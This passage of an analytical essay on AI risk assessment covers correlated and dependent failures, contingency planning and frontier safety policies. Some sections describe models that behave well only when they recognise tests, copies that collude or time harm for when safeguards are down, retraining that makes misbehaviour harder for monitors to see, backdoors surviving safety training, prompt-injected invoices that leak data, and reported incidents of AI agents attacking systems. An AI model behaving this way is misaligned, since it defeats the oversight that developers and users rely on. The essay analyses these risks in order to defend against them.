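In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) consider precise probabilities unsuitable for events with little or no history. Under their framework, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results in a report card. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula has three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the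 chance that harm follows.

Bands discourage people from arguing over a second decimal place, but they can hide differences that matter. One loss in 625 years and one in 116 years both fall in the band between one in 1,000 years and one in 100 years, so adding the false order would not change the band.

Wisakanto and colleagues also doubt that ordinary trees are enough. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts in the same way, and an AI system may fail in a way that the tree doesn't include. Their framework therefore also has assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting for hazards that a list of familiar accidents would omit.

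### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that numbers are useful because they can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, its makers have to review it. A forecast of a "significant" rise is much harder to disprove. Numbers also let a regulator compare a risk with a tolerable level, as in aviation, and help experts find the exact step where they disagree.

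In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. None of the frameworks called for estimating probabilities. They listed dangerous capabilities and set out what the company would do if a test detected one. Collman and his co-authors argue that this approach implies confidence that any risk missing from the list or the test results is small enough to ignore.

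Under one proposal, companies would estimate the chance of overlooking a dangerous capability, of failing to detect it, and of having no adequate safeguard, along with the risk that remains. These estimates are much like the steps of an event tree. The proposal's proponents think even a guess is better than nothing, because others can criticise it and the company can update it. They also expect honest figures to show that development is too dangerous to continue, but a reader can reject that forecast and still accept the argument for publishing the figures.

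The opposing worry is that people will trust a number more than the evidence warrants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, warns that scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide up a budget. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify, and loss of control over an AI has no relevant historical data. The review also notes that the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI remain underexplored.

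The two camps overlap. Murray and Wisakanto are among the review's many authors, and Rogero worked on both the MIRI essay and the framework that uses bands. The review focuses on how to present numbers without hiding the uncertainty or the variety of ways harm could happen, and does not reject their use.

Publishing a range partly addresses the worry about false precision. Collman and colleagues argue that a very uncertain estimate is the correct result when understanding is poor. But a range covers only the causes in the model. Readers could not have told from the company's first range, from one loss in 8,700 years to one in 45, that the false order was missing. More careful estimates of the same four steps would have narrowed the range without revealing the omission.

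Avoiding numbers doesn't solve this problem, because an analyst who describes the risk as "low" may have overlooked the same cause. The case for using numbers is therefore stronger, as long as nobody treats them as measurements. They are most useful for comparing changes to one system within one model, because many of the errors affect both sides. They are much weaker as proof that a system meets a fixed limit. Even a comparison can mislead if the diagram omits a shared cause, as the misplaced effort on the clerk shows, so reviewers should check the diagram before discussing the figures.

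### What an honest estimate displays

The EU's Code of Practice accepts scores, matrices and probability distributions, but Ziosi and colleagues find that it lacks specific guidance on presenting them faithfully. Collman and colleagues ask for the total risk, the reliability of the safeguards, the balance between false alarms and missed dangers in testing, the risk the company will accept, and an explanation of every number. For failures that happen together, a reader also needs to see:

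- the range and the average as well as the best estimate
- each shared cause, with the result both with and without it
- whether each figure comes from a test, a record or someone's judgement
- the experts' separate answers and reasons, especially where they split into camps
- the allowance for causes nobody has listed, even if it is zero
- the version of the AI system and the date.

The most important figure for the invoice service, the 2% for false orders, is a guess, so the company should show how the result changes if it is wrong. At 0.5%, the false-order path alone produces one loss in 500 years, which is already the most the company is willing to tolerate. At 8%, it produces one loss in 31 years.

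## When the hazard depends on the AI system

The event tree for the invoice service assumes one attack a year, however the assistant behaves. But thieves who hear that the assistant obeys hidden instructions will attack more often, so the assistant's weakness increases the attack rate. This makes the theft a dependent hazard, and multiplying probabilities in the usual way can badly underestimate the risk from such hazards.

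### From one in a million to 1.5 in a thousand

Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that a hazard arises, a 1% chance that the safeguards fail and a 1% chance that the response fails. Multiplying the three gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This is correct only if the three are independent. The general rule uses conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

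P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(safeguards fail | hazard) × P(response fails | hazard and safeguards fail)

If the hazard raises the second figure to 30% and the third to 50%, the result is

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 1.5 in a thousand.

That is 1,500 times the first estimate, and ordinary records may not reveal it. For example, the hazard might be present in 100 of 10,000 tasks, with the safeguards failing in 30 of those 100 and in 70 of the other 9,900. An auditor would correctly report an overall failure rate of 1%. Similarly, a response team that succeeds in 99 of 100 quiet rehearsals could still fail half the time in a real emergency.

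An analyst can handle an ordinary shared cause by adding a branch to the tree, as with the false order, and use the result until the facts change. A hazard that depends on the AI system is harder to estimate because the developer's own work can change the facts. A test, repair or expansion in February may make a January estimate wrong by March.

### Failures that enlarge the shock

AI systems tend to be most reliable in conditions that resemble their training. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes what might happen if a society that relies on many such systems suffers a large shock, such as a war or a natural disaster. Some systems fail because the shock puts them in unfamiliar conditions. Their failures disturb the conditions in which other systems work, so more systems fail and the shock grows. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He worries mainly that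 people could come to depend on automation too heavily to recover from one. In his scenario, some systems also seek influence for themselves, and the breakdown removes their reason to behave well.

A simple model shows how quickly such a chain can grow. If each failure causes k further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

| Further failures caused by each failure (k) | Total failures from one |
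|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. If k reaches 1, the chain can continue until no systems are left to fail. An industry that gradually connects more AI systems to one another may therefore see little change for years and then suddenly become fragile. Treating k as fixed also makes the model too optimistic. A larger shock takes systems further from familiar conditions and leaves human helpers with more calls than they can answer, so k may rise during the event.

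Christiano's account is a scenario, and nobody has observed a failure of this kind on the scale he describes. In the comments on his post, he wrote that, on balance, he expected people to align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that a society would stay in partial control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control. In the simple model, such fixes lower k, provided the systems making them don't fail in the same conditions.

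### Trading models that sell together

Financial regulators worry about a smaller version of the same loop. Suppose the price of a bond falls by 1%, and trading models respond by selling enough to push it down by another k%. The formula above then gives a total fall of 2% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.9. Economists call a risk endogenous when the behaviour of the people or systems in a market creates it or makes it worse.

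The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains why AI might raise k. Firms that use the same few models or data sets may take similar positions, and a sudden loss may force them all to sell at once. Even a firm that manages its own risk well can contribute, because it has little reason to consider how its sales affect others. The report also raises the possibility that a trading model might learn that it earns more during market stress and act to make stress more likely. This would raise the probability of the hazard itself, and the model's managers might not know.

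The Bank of England also says AI could make markets steadier. Better use of data might leave fewer firms exposed when prices move, and investors might become less alike if investment managers can tailor products to each client.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) show in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the type of AI matters a great deal. They simulated a fund whose investors were all AI agents. Each investor could cash in its shares for a small but certain return, or stay and risk getting nothing. A very weak fund failed whatever the investors did, and a very strong one survived even if they all left. In between, the outcome depended on how many stayed.

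Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. All of these investors cashed in, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Each time a fund failed during training, the program lowered the value it gave to staying. Once leaving had the higher value, the program had little chance to learn that staying would often have paid better. Similar bad experiences had taught all of these investors to cash in, so they didn't need to copy or contact one another to make the same choice.

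Other investors were language models, and they never withdrew their money when the fund was strong. When it was moderately strong, some withdrew and others didn't, although they were identical and had the same instructions, because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Copies of one model therefore don't always act alike, even on the same input. When the researchers gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action. The same change had no effect on the Q-learning investors, so a remedy that works for one kind of AI may not work for another.

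*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also suggests that language models are calmer than people. In its simulated markets, they relied more on what an asset was really worth and didn't produce the large bubbles that human traders do. But their strategies also varied less, which could be a weakness if they all misjudge an asset the same way. Both studies are simulations, and a simulated fund run in which each investor chooses only once leaves out most of what happens in a real market.

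The danger is still mostly in the future. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) said they could grow rapidly and asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets.

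The G20's Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) has consulted on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Good practice at each institution will help, but it can't remove herding on its own, because herding comes from many institutions acting alike, even if each is well run.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results understate how often it will misbehave after release. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that some models behave differently in testing.

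A model may have learned during training that artificial-looking tasks are graded strictly, which would affect the test in the same way as a plan to deceive.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test queries and always behaves well on those. On the others it misbehaves with probability q. The test will then show a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − r) × q.

If a model never misbehaves on queries it identifies as tests, and misbehaves on one in 1,000 of the others, its measured misbehaviour rate will depend on how many tests it identifies. If it identifies 90% of them, the developer will measure a rate of one in 10,000. Queries in real use contain fewer signs of a test. If the model mistakes 5% of them for tests, it will misbehave on 9.5 in every 10,000, which is 9.5 times the measured rate.

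Clean tests are also weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. Tests that the model recognises as tests provide no evidence about q, so only the ones it does not recognise count towards n.

| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the model recognised | Tests that count | Upper bound on q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |
| All | 0 | none |

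Running more tests of the same kind is a poor remedy. If the AI system recognises 99% of tests as tests, a developer would need 300,000 clean tests to get the bound that 3,000 unrecognised tests would give.

A developer can estimate r by giving the model a mixture of tests and real tasks and asking it to sort them. That shows whether the model can tell them apart, but the model may not act on that ability. A better experiment is to give the model the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If it misbehaves equally often in both, recognising tests probably isn't distorting the results, at least for that behaviour. Developers should repeat the comparison with every new model, because a more capable model may notice signs that the last one missed.

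Replaying real conversations also helps, because the queries come from real users. If the forecast turns out too low after release, the model may have recognised the test, or the simulated tools may have responded differently from real ones.

Claude made the opposite mistake in the Irregular incidents when it took real systems for simulated ones and attacked them. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its actions are real is dangerous in any setting where it can make this mistake.

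### Copies that act together

The fleet of 1,000 copies with one shared flaw had the same average number of failures as a fleet whose copies failed independently. If the copies can communicate, that average can rise.

Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain weakness in its surroundings on a given day. On average one copy finds it, and if the copies can't communicate, one copy misuses it. The chance that at least one finds it is

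1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If that copy can tell all the others, all 1,000 know about the weakness on 63% of days, which averages about 632 copies a day. Each copy is unchanged, so testing them one at a time won't reveal the difference. AI agents can share their findings this way, as OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Two copies with the same aim don't always need to communicate to collude, since each may work out what the other is likely to do. This is especially a problem when one model supervises another, which is why Dung and Mai list collusion as a failure mode of training methods in which AI systems rate or correct one another. In a debate between two models, for example, both debaters might work against the human judge, who relies on each to expose the other's errors. The Bank of England is similarly concerned that trading models might learn to collude without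 their managers intending or noticing it.

A shared flaw takes effect whenever its trigger occurs, usually while the safeguards are working. Copies of an AI system that share an aim might instead act only when the safeguards are weak, so the failure rates a developer measured on ordinary days wouldn't apply.

### Repairs that change the hazard

After an incident, a developer will usually retrain the model to prevent similar ones. Reports include only the incidents that the monitor detects, so a later fall in reports could mean that the retraining made incidents rarer, made them harder to detect, or both.

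Suppose a model takes 100 bad actions a month and the monitor catches 80 of them. The developer retrains the model on those 80 cases, and the next month the monitor catches eight. At least three things could explain the drop.

| | Caught | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After: the model does less of everything bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| After: the model does less of what the monitor recognises | 8 | 20 | 28 |
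| After: the model does the same things less visibly | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The monitor's log is identical in all three cases. In the third case, the developer has made no progress and has lost most of its warning signs. It may also relax other precautions because the problem seems solved, which would make the next incident worse.

There is some reason to take the bad cases seriously. Dung and Mai worry that altering a model's internal activity during training may teach it to deceive better rather than to stop deceiving. They also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and three standard kinds of safety training together could still fail to remove it. The experiment shows that a flaw can survive retraining, but not how often such flaws arise by accident.

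A developer can distinguish the three cases with a second check that played no part in the retraining, such as a different monitor or people who read a random sample of the model's actions. If the second check found 20 bad actions in a sample before the retraining and finds two afterwards, the improvement is probably real. If it still finds 20, the model has only become harder for the first monitor to catch. Once the developer uses the second check's findings for training, that check has the same weakness as the first, so the developer needs to keep some checks permanently out of training.

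Repairs can also change a hazard outside the model. Breeden gives the example of software patches, which fix a weakness but also let attackers work out what the weakness was. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger. Installing it in a hurry is also risky, as with the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

### The adversary objection

The online magazine Foom covered Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, and a reader on the discussion forum LessWrong objected to the whole approach. The reader argued that correlations don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can cause failures that wouldn't normally happen together to do so, and that AI safety should therefore learn only from fields that face such adversaries. The reader said the comparison might be useful for current systems, and the article's author agreed that the criticism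 was valid.

Suppose each of three safeguards is down 1% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three would be down at the same time for one minute in a million, or about one minute every two years. If an AI system did something harmful at a random moment, at least one safeguard would almost certainly be working. But a system that could monitor all three could wait for the minute when none was working, so independence would delay the harm without preventing it.

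However, the example depends on what the adversary can see and do. If it can't tell which safeguards are working, it can't time its actions for when they are all down, and at least one will be working in 999,999 cases out of a million. One minute may also be too short to do much harm. Limits on access and capability therefore restrict what even a very clever adversary can coordinate.

Limits on access can cap losses without any estimate of probability. Suppose the invoice company's bank refuses to pay out more than $10,000 a day through the assistant's account, and an accountant compares the account with the original invoices every evening. An adversary that controlled the assistant, the monitor and the clerk's summary could steal at most $10,000 before the accountant could notice. If the accountant checked only once every five working days, it could steal up to $50,000. The limit has to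 apply to all copies of the assistant together, because 1,000 copies with separate $10,000 limits could pay out $10 million a day.

This reply also has weaknesses. A limit is itself a safeguard, and an adversary might change it or persuade someone to raise it. Limits on capability are less secure than limits on access, because developers use tests to learn what a model can do, and a model that recognises a test might not show its full ability. Developers also face commercial pressure to loosen limits, since an assistant with more access is usually more useful.

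The objection does rule out one use of correlation, because a beta factor from ordinary operation, or a ratio of joint failures from random tests, doesn't predict what an intelligent adversary will achieve. But searching for shared parts is still useful, and an adversary makes it more urgent. If a minimal cut set contains only the document reader, an adversary needs to corrupt just that one part to get a false payment through. If the company adds a check that works from the original PDF, the adversary has to defeat that as well. Dung and Mai's comparison already partly answers the objection, because its seven failure modes include deception and collusion.

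### Estimates and limits that still work

An analyst who asks for a conditional estimate should describe the circumstances in full, because otherwise the answer may be about an ordinary day. For example, the analyst could ask how often the clerk misses a bad payment at the end of the month, when 600 drafts are waiting and the monitor has already approved the payment. The company can measure this by planting errors under those conditions. It should also record which changes would make the estimate out of date, such as retraining the model, giving it a new tool or doubling the number of copies.

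When nobody can estimate how three events depend on one another, planners can use a worst-case bound that makes no assumption about the dependence. The probability that all three occur is never higher than the probability of the least likely one, because they can't all occur unless that one does.

| Assumption, if each has an overall probability of 1% | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| The three are independent | 1 in a million |
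| The hazard raises the others to 30% and 50% | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| The safeguards and the response always fail when the hazard arises | 1 in 100 |

If one in 100 is tolerable, nobody needs to argue about correlation. If only one in a million is tolerable, the safety case depends entirely on independence, and a regulator should ask for strong evidence of it. The bound also assumes that the 1% figures are correct, and they may not stay correct for long when the hazard depends on the AI system. In that situation, a limit on the damage, such as the bank's daily maximum, is more useful than a limit on the probability.

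Stress tests of a whole system can reveal feedback loops that tests of its parts miss. Breeden describes exercises in which financial firms decide what to do in a crisis, learn what the others have done, and decide again over several rounds. Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden replied that the Bank of England was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing. In its *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements plans, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, to observe language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project was still under way in June 2026.

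Such simulations should use the same mix of systems that is in operation. The fund experiment's results would have been reassuring with only language models and alarming with only Q-learning. A market of language models may also poorly represent one that includes people, since the models didn't reproduce the bubbles that form among human traders.

A developer can run a similar exercise with many copies of a model, its real monitors and a realistic number of staff. Suppose the developer makes 10 copies fail and counts 20 failures in total before the chain stops. For a shock of that size, k is about 0.5. If making 100 copies fail leads to 1,000 failures in total, k has risen to about 0.9, and small tests alone would have understated the risk. The copies may recognise the exercise as a test, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

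The most dependable safeguards don't rely on the model's cooperation. The measures that Breeden suggests exploring for financial markets include building public policy aims into the objectives of trading agents and automatically halting trading across the whole market. The first works only if the agents pursue those objectives as intended, but the halt would work whatever the agents were trying to do, as long as they had no control over it. Similarly, an instruction not to use the internet works only if the model follows it, so a test environment with no connection is more dependable.

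Cooperation may also decline over time, so developers need alternatives ready. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve. If models began to resist being switched off, for example, developers could change to a previously developed training method that makes this less likely.

Hard limits also stop legitimate work. A market halt blocks sensible trades along with panicked ones. The bank's limit of $10,000 would block payment of a valid $12,000 invoice, so the company needs a way to pay it without going through the assistant.

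## Deciding which failures need a contingency plan

An inventory of shared parts can identify hundreds of possible failures, more than any organisation can write, equip and rehearse plans for. Expected loss (how often a failure happens multiplied by the damage it does) is a poor guide to which failures need a contingency plan, although it is a good guide to what to repair.

### Four failures of the invoice service

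Suppose the assistant in the invoice service can now also email suppliers with questions, and the bank hasn't yet set a daily limit on payments. The company is considering four failures:

- The assistant pays an invoice twice because the supplier sent it twice.
- The AI provider has an outage, which stops both the assistant and the monitor.
- Instructions hidden in a batch of invoices make the copies that read them email suppliers' bank details to a thief.
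- An update makes the document reader misread the account number on every invoice.

| Failure | How often | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | 250 a year | $400 | $100,000 |
| Provider outage | 2 a year | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Data leak | 1 in 200 years | $3 million | $15,000 |
| Faulty reader update | 1 in 50 years | $500,000 | $10,000 |

The staff already know how to deal with duplicate payments, because they happen about once every working day. The company therefore needs a software check for repeated invoice numbers rather than a contingency plan, even though duplicate payments would come first if it planned by expected loss. It could spend up to $100,000 a year on the check.

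A contingency plan is most useful when people would otherwise have to improvise and would probably do it badly. Six criteria help identify those cases. Severity is the damage from a single event, however rare. Reversibility matters because a supplier can return a duplicate payment, but nobody can take back a leaked account number. The time from the first sign to the harm determines whether staff can work out a response after the failure begins. They probably can if they have a week, but if they have ten minutes, someone must have made the decisions beforehand.

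The fourth criterion is whether the company can verify that its prevention works. Engineers can thoroughly test a check for repeated invoice numbers, but no number of tests can show that every hidden instruction will fail. A plan is also worth more if the same response serves several failures, and less if a false alarm is expensive. The table below gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, with more points meaning a stronger case for a plan.

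| Failure | Severe | Hard to reverse | Fast | Prevention hard to verify | Response serves other failures | False alarms cheap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Faulty reader update | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Provider outage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Duplicate payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The data leak moves from third place to first, and duplicate payments fall from first to last. Adding up points treats a point for speed as equal to a point for severity, so the company should check whether the order depends on the weights. Here the order stays the same if the company leaves out any one criterion. The outage overtakes the reader update only if verification counts more than three times as much as each other criterion.

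### What a plan is worth

The points ignore probability, so they can't show whether a plan is worth its cost. On average, a plan pays for itself if

p × (loss without the plan − loss with it) > yearly cost of readiness + yearly cost of false alarms,

where p is the chance of the failure in a year.

Suppose that stopping every copy at once would cut the loss from a data leak from $3 million to $500,000. If a leak is expected once every 200 years, the plan would save an average of $12,500 a year. If readiness costs $5,000 a year and each false alarm costs $4,000, the plan is worth having with one false alarm a year, when it costs $9,000 in total, but not with two, when it costs $13,000.

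But the same stop would also cut the loss from a faulty reader update, say from $500,000 to $100,000, which is worth another $8,000 a year. The plan is now worth $20,500 a year, which easily covers its cost with two false alarms. Even if leaks are ten times rarer than the company thinks, the plan is worth $9,250, which just covers its cost with one false alarm. The value of a response that works for several failures therefore depends less on any one estimate, which helps when the estimates are guesses.

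### Dropping what is improbable

Many industries screen accidents by probability and drop any that fall below a threshold. This keeps the list manageable and saves planners from spending time on events as unlikely as meteorite strikes. But when failures share a cause, screening can easily drop some that need a contingency plan.

One problem is that the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the list. If the company drops everything rarer than once in 100 years, the faulty reader update, expected once in 50 years, stays on the list. If the analyst instead lists ten equally likely kinds of faulty update separately, each is expected once in 500 years, and the company drops all ten.

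The estimate may also be wrong by more than the gap between it and the threshold. The first event tree for a stolen payment gave one loss in 625 years. A company that dropped everything rarer than one in 500 years would have missed the false order that raised the risk to one in 116 years. Screening is safer after the analyst has grouped the entries by shared cause, and only if the high end of the estimate's range is also below the threshold.

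### Planning by consequence

In the 1970s, American state officials had to write emergency plans for the areas around nuclear plants, and they wanted to know what kind of accident to plan for. A task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Environmental Protection Agency answered in a 1978 report, NUREG-0396. The task force chose to base the plans mainly on the consequences of a range of accidents, up to and including a melted reactor core, after considering probability and cost-effectiveness as alternatives.

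The report recommended two emergency planning zones. Within about 10 miles of a plant, people might have to shelter or leave quickly to avoid a passing radioactive cloud. Within about 50 miles, the main concern was contaminated food, milk and water, which would leave more time to act. Most core melts would not produce doses beyond 10 miles high enough to call for shelter or evacuation, and even the worst would generally not produce immediately life-threatening doses there. Detailed plans for the inner zone would also give officials a base for expanding the response if an accident was worse than expected.

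The task force used probabilities, but an important part of its analysis assumed that the core had already melted and estimated how likely a dangerous dose would be at each distance. A planner can make that estimate without determining how often cores melt.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC endorsed the report as a basis for state and local plans. Federal rules still referred to it for the zones around power reactors in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations. Zone sizes for other nuclear facilities, whose hazards differ, are decided case by case.

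An AI developer can start by assuming that the filter, the monitor and the human check have all failed, then ask who would be harmed, how soon, and what would help them. The answers will often be the same whatever made the safeguards fail, so one plan can cover causes that nobody has listed.

The comparison is imperfect because a reactor core holds a known amount of radioactive material, so engineers can estimate how far the harm might reach. An AI developer usually has no such figure unless it has imposed one, such as a daily maximum on payments. Without a limit, someone can always imagine a worse accident, so planning by consequence has no obvious place to stop. Developers can partly address this with the two-zone approach, planning in detail for part of the range and preparing to expand beyond it.

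### When nobody agrees on the probability

Robust decision making looks for actions that work acceptably well across many possible futures, instead of the best action for the most likely one. An analyst using this method tests each candidate plan against hundreds of plausible futures, finds the conditions in which it does badly, and tries to improve it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts robust decision making with "predict-then-act" planning, in which people may argue about the forecast and never act, or trust it and be unprepared when it turns out wrong.

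This example uses four possible futures. For the data leak alone, the invoice company could have no plan, stop every copy at each alarm, or only hold outgoing emails until someone has checked them. Holding emails cuts the cost of a false alarm from $4,000 to $500. But it leaves the copies running, so the thief may get some of the data another way, and a leak would still cost $1.5 million. Both plans cost $5,000 a year to maintain. The table gives the average yearly cost of each option, including losses.

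| Future | No plan | Stop every copy | Hold emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak every 2,000 years, 1 false alarm a year | $1,500 | $9,250 | $6,250 |
| Leak every 2,000 years, 20 false alarms a year | $1,500 | $85,250 | $15,750 |
| Leak every 20 years, 1 false alarm a year | $150,000 | $34,000 | $80,500 |
| Leak every 20 years, 20 false alarms a year | $150,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 |
| Largest regret | $116,000 | $83,750 | $46,500 |

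Regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. Holding emails is the best choice in only one of the four futures, but its largest regret is smaller than that of either other option. At the company's point estimate of one leak in 200 years and one false alarm a year, stopping every copy would be cheapest, at $11,500.

Holding emails does worst when leaks are common, so the company could improve the plan by holding emails at first and switching to stopping every copy if it sees two near misses in a year.

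The robust method is better than a point estimate when the best choice changes within the plausible range of failure rates. With one false alarm a year, stopping every copy is cheapest if leaks happen more often than about once in 280 years, and having no plan is cheapest if they are rarer. If the estimate is once in 200 years but the true rate could be ten times higher or lower, either choice could be the cheapest. If the whole range were above or below once in 280 years, a point estimate would give the same answer with less work. A point estimate is also better for frequent failures such as duplicate payments, where the company has good data.

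Choosing the futures still takes judgement, and one extreme future can decide the result. If the company added a future with a leak every year, holding emails would have a regret of about $1 million, and stopping every copy would become the most robust option. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose the futures and why.

### The thresholds developers use

Developers of the most capable AI models publish policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found 12 companies with such policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Most of the policies define thresholds by what a model could do, not by how probable harm is, so they are closer to planning by consequence than to screening by probability.

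| Policy | Areas with thresholds | What a developer does at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Applies its planned protections and reports on the remaining risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that improves itself | At "High", adds safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too |
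| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Applies security and deployment measures |

OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its Critical Capability Levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so.

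Anthropic has changed its position on pausing more than once. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise was itself a contingency plan, and Collman and colleagues found nothing like it in the four other frameworks they examined. Anthropic had removed the financial promise by March 2025, although its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

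The February 2026 revision ended the unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps this approach, explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

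The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely regard this as a broken commitment. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but the new rule is a weak contingency plan because its triggers depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have the information to tell whether one of the two situations applies.

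A company can still pause without a rule that requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. That is slight evidence that a pause needn't frighten investors, but it doesn't show what a long pause would cost.

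### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

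New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. Anthropic uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with the legal definition separately.

The California definition could exclude some of the failures planners most need to consider. If a shared flaw made a model misread the same drug label in hundreds of hospitals and 60 patients died, the number of deaths would be high enough to qualify, but the model would not have built a weapon, committed an intentional crime or escaped control. The definition also leaves it unclear whether a thousand copies of a model that each cause $2 million of damage on the same day would count as one incident or a thousand.

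The EU's Code of Practice leaves more to the developer. Developers that sign it define tiers for each systemic risk, based mostly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well its safeguards work. It could use this margin to allow for safeguards that fail together, but the Code doesn't set the margin's size.

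### Plans for several safeguards failing together

These policies and laws mostly sort risks by type of harm, and none explicitly requires a plan for several safeguards failing at once. SB 53 comes close, because it requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But developers could comply by describing a separate response for each type of harm, and those responses might all rely on the same monitor.

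Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence. One misaligned system could then defeat both a safeguard and the test of whether it works. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation, which may help prevent such a failure, but it doesn't include a plan for what to do if the evidence turns out to be false.

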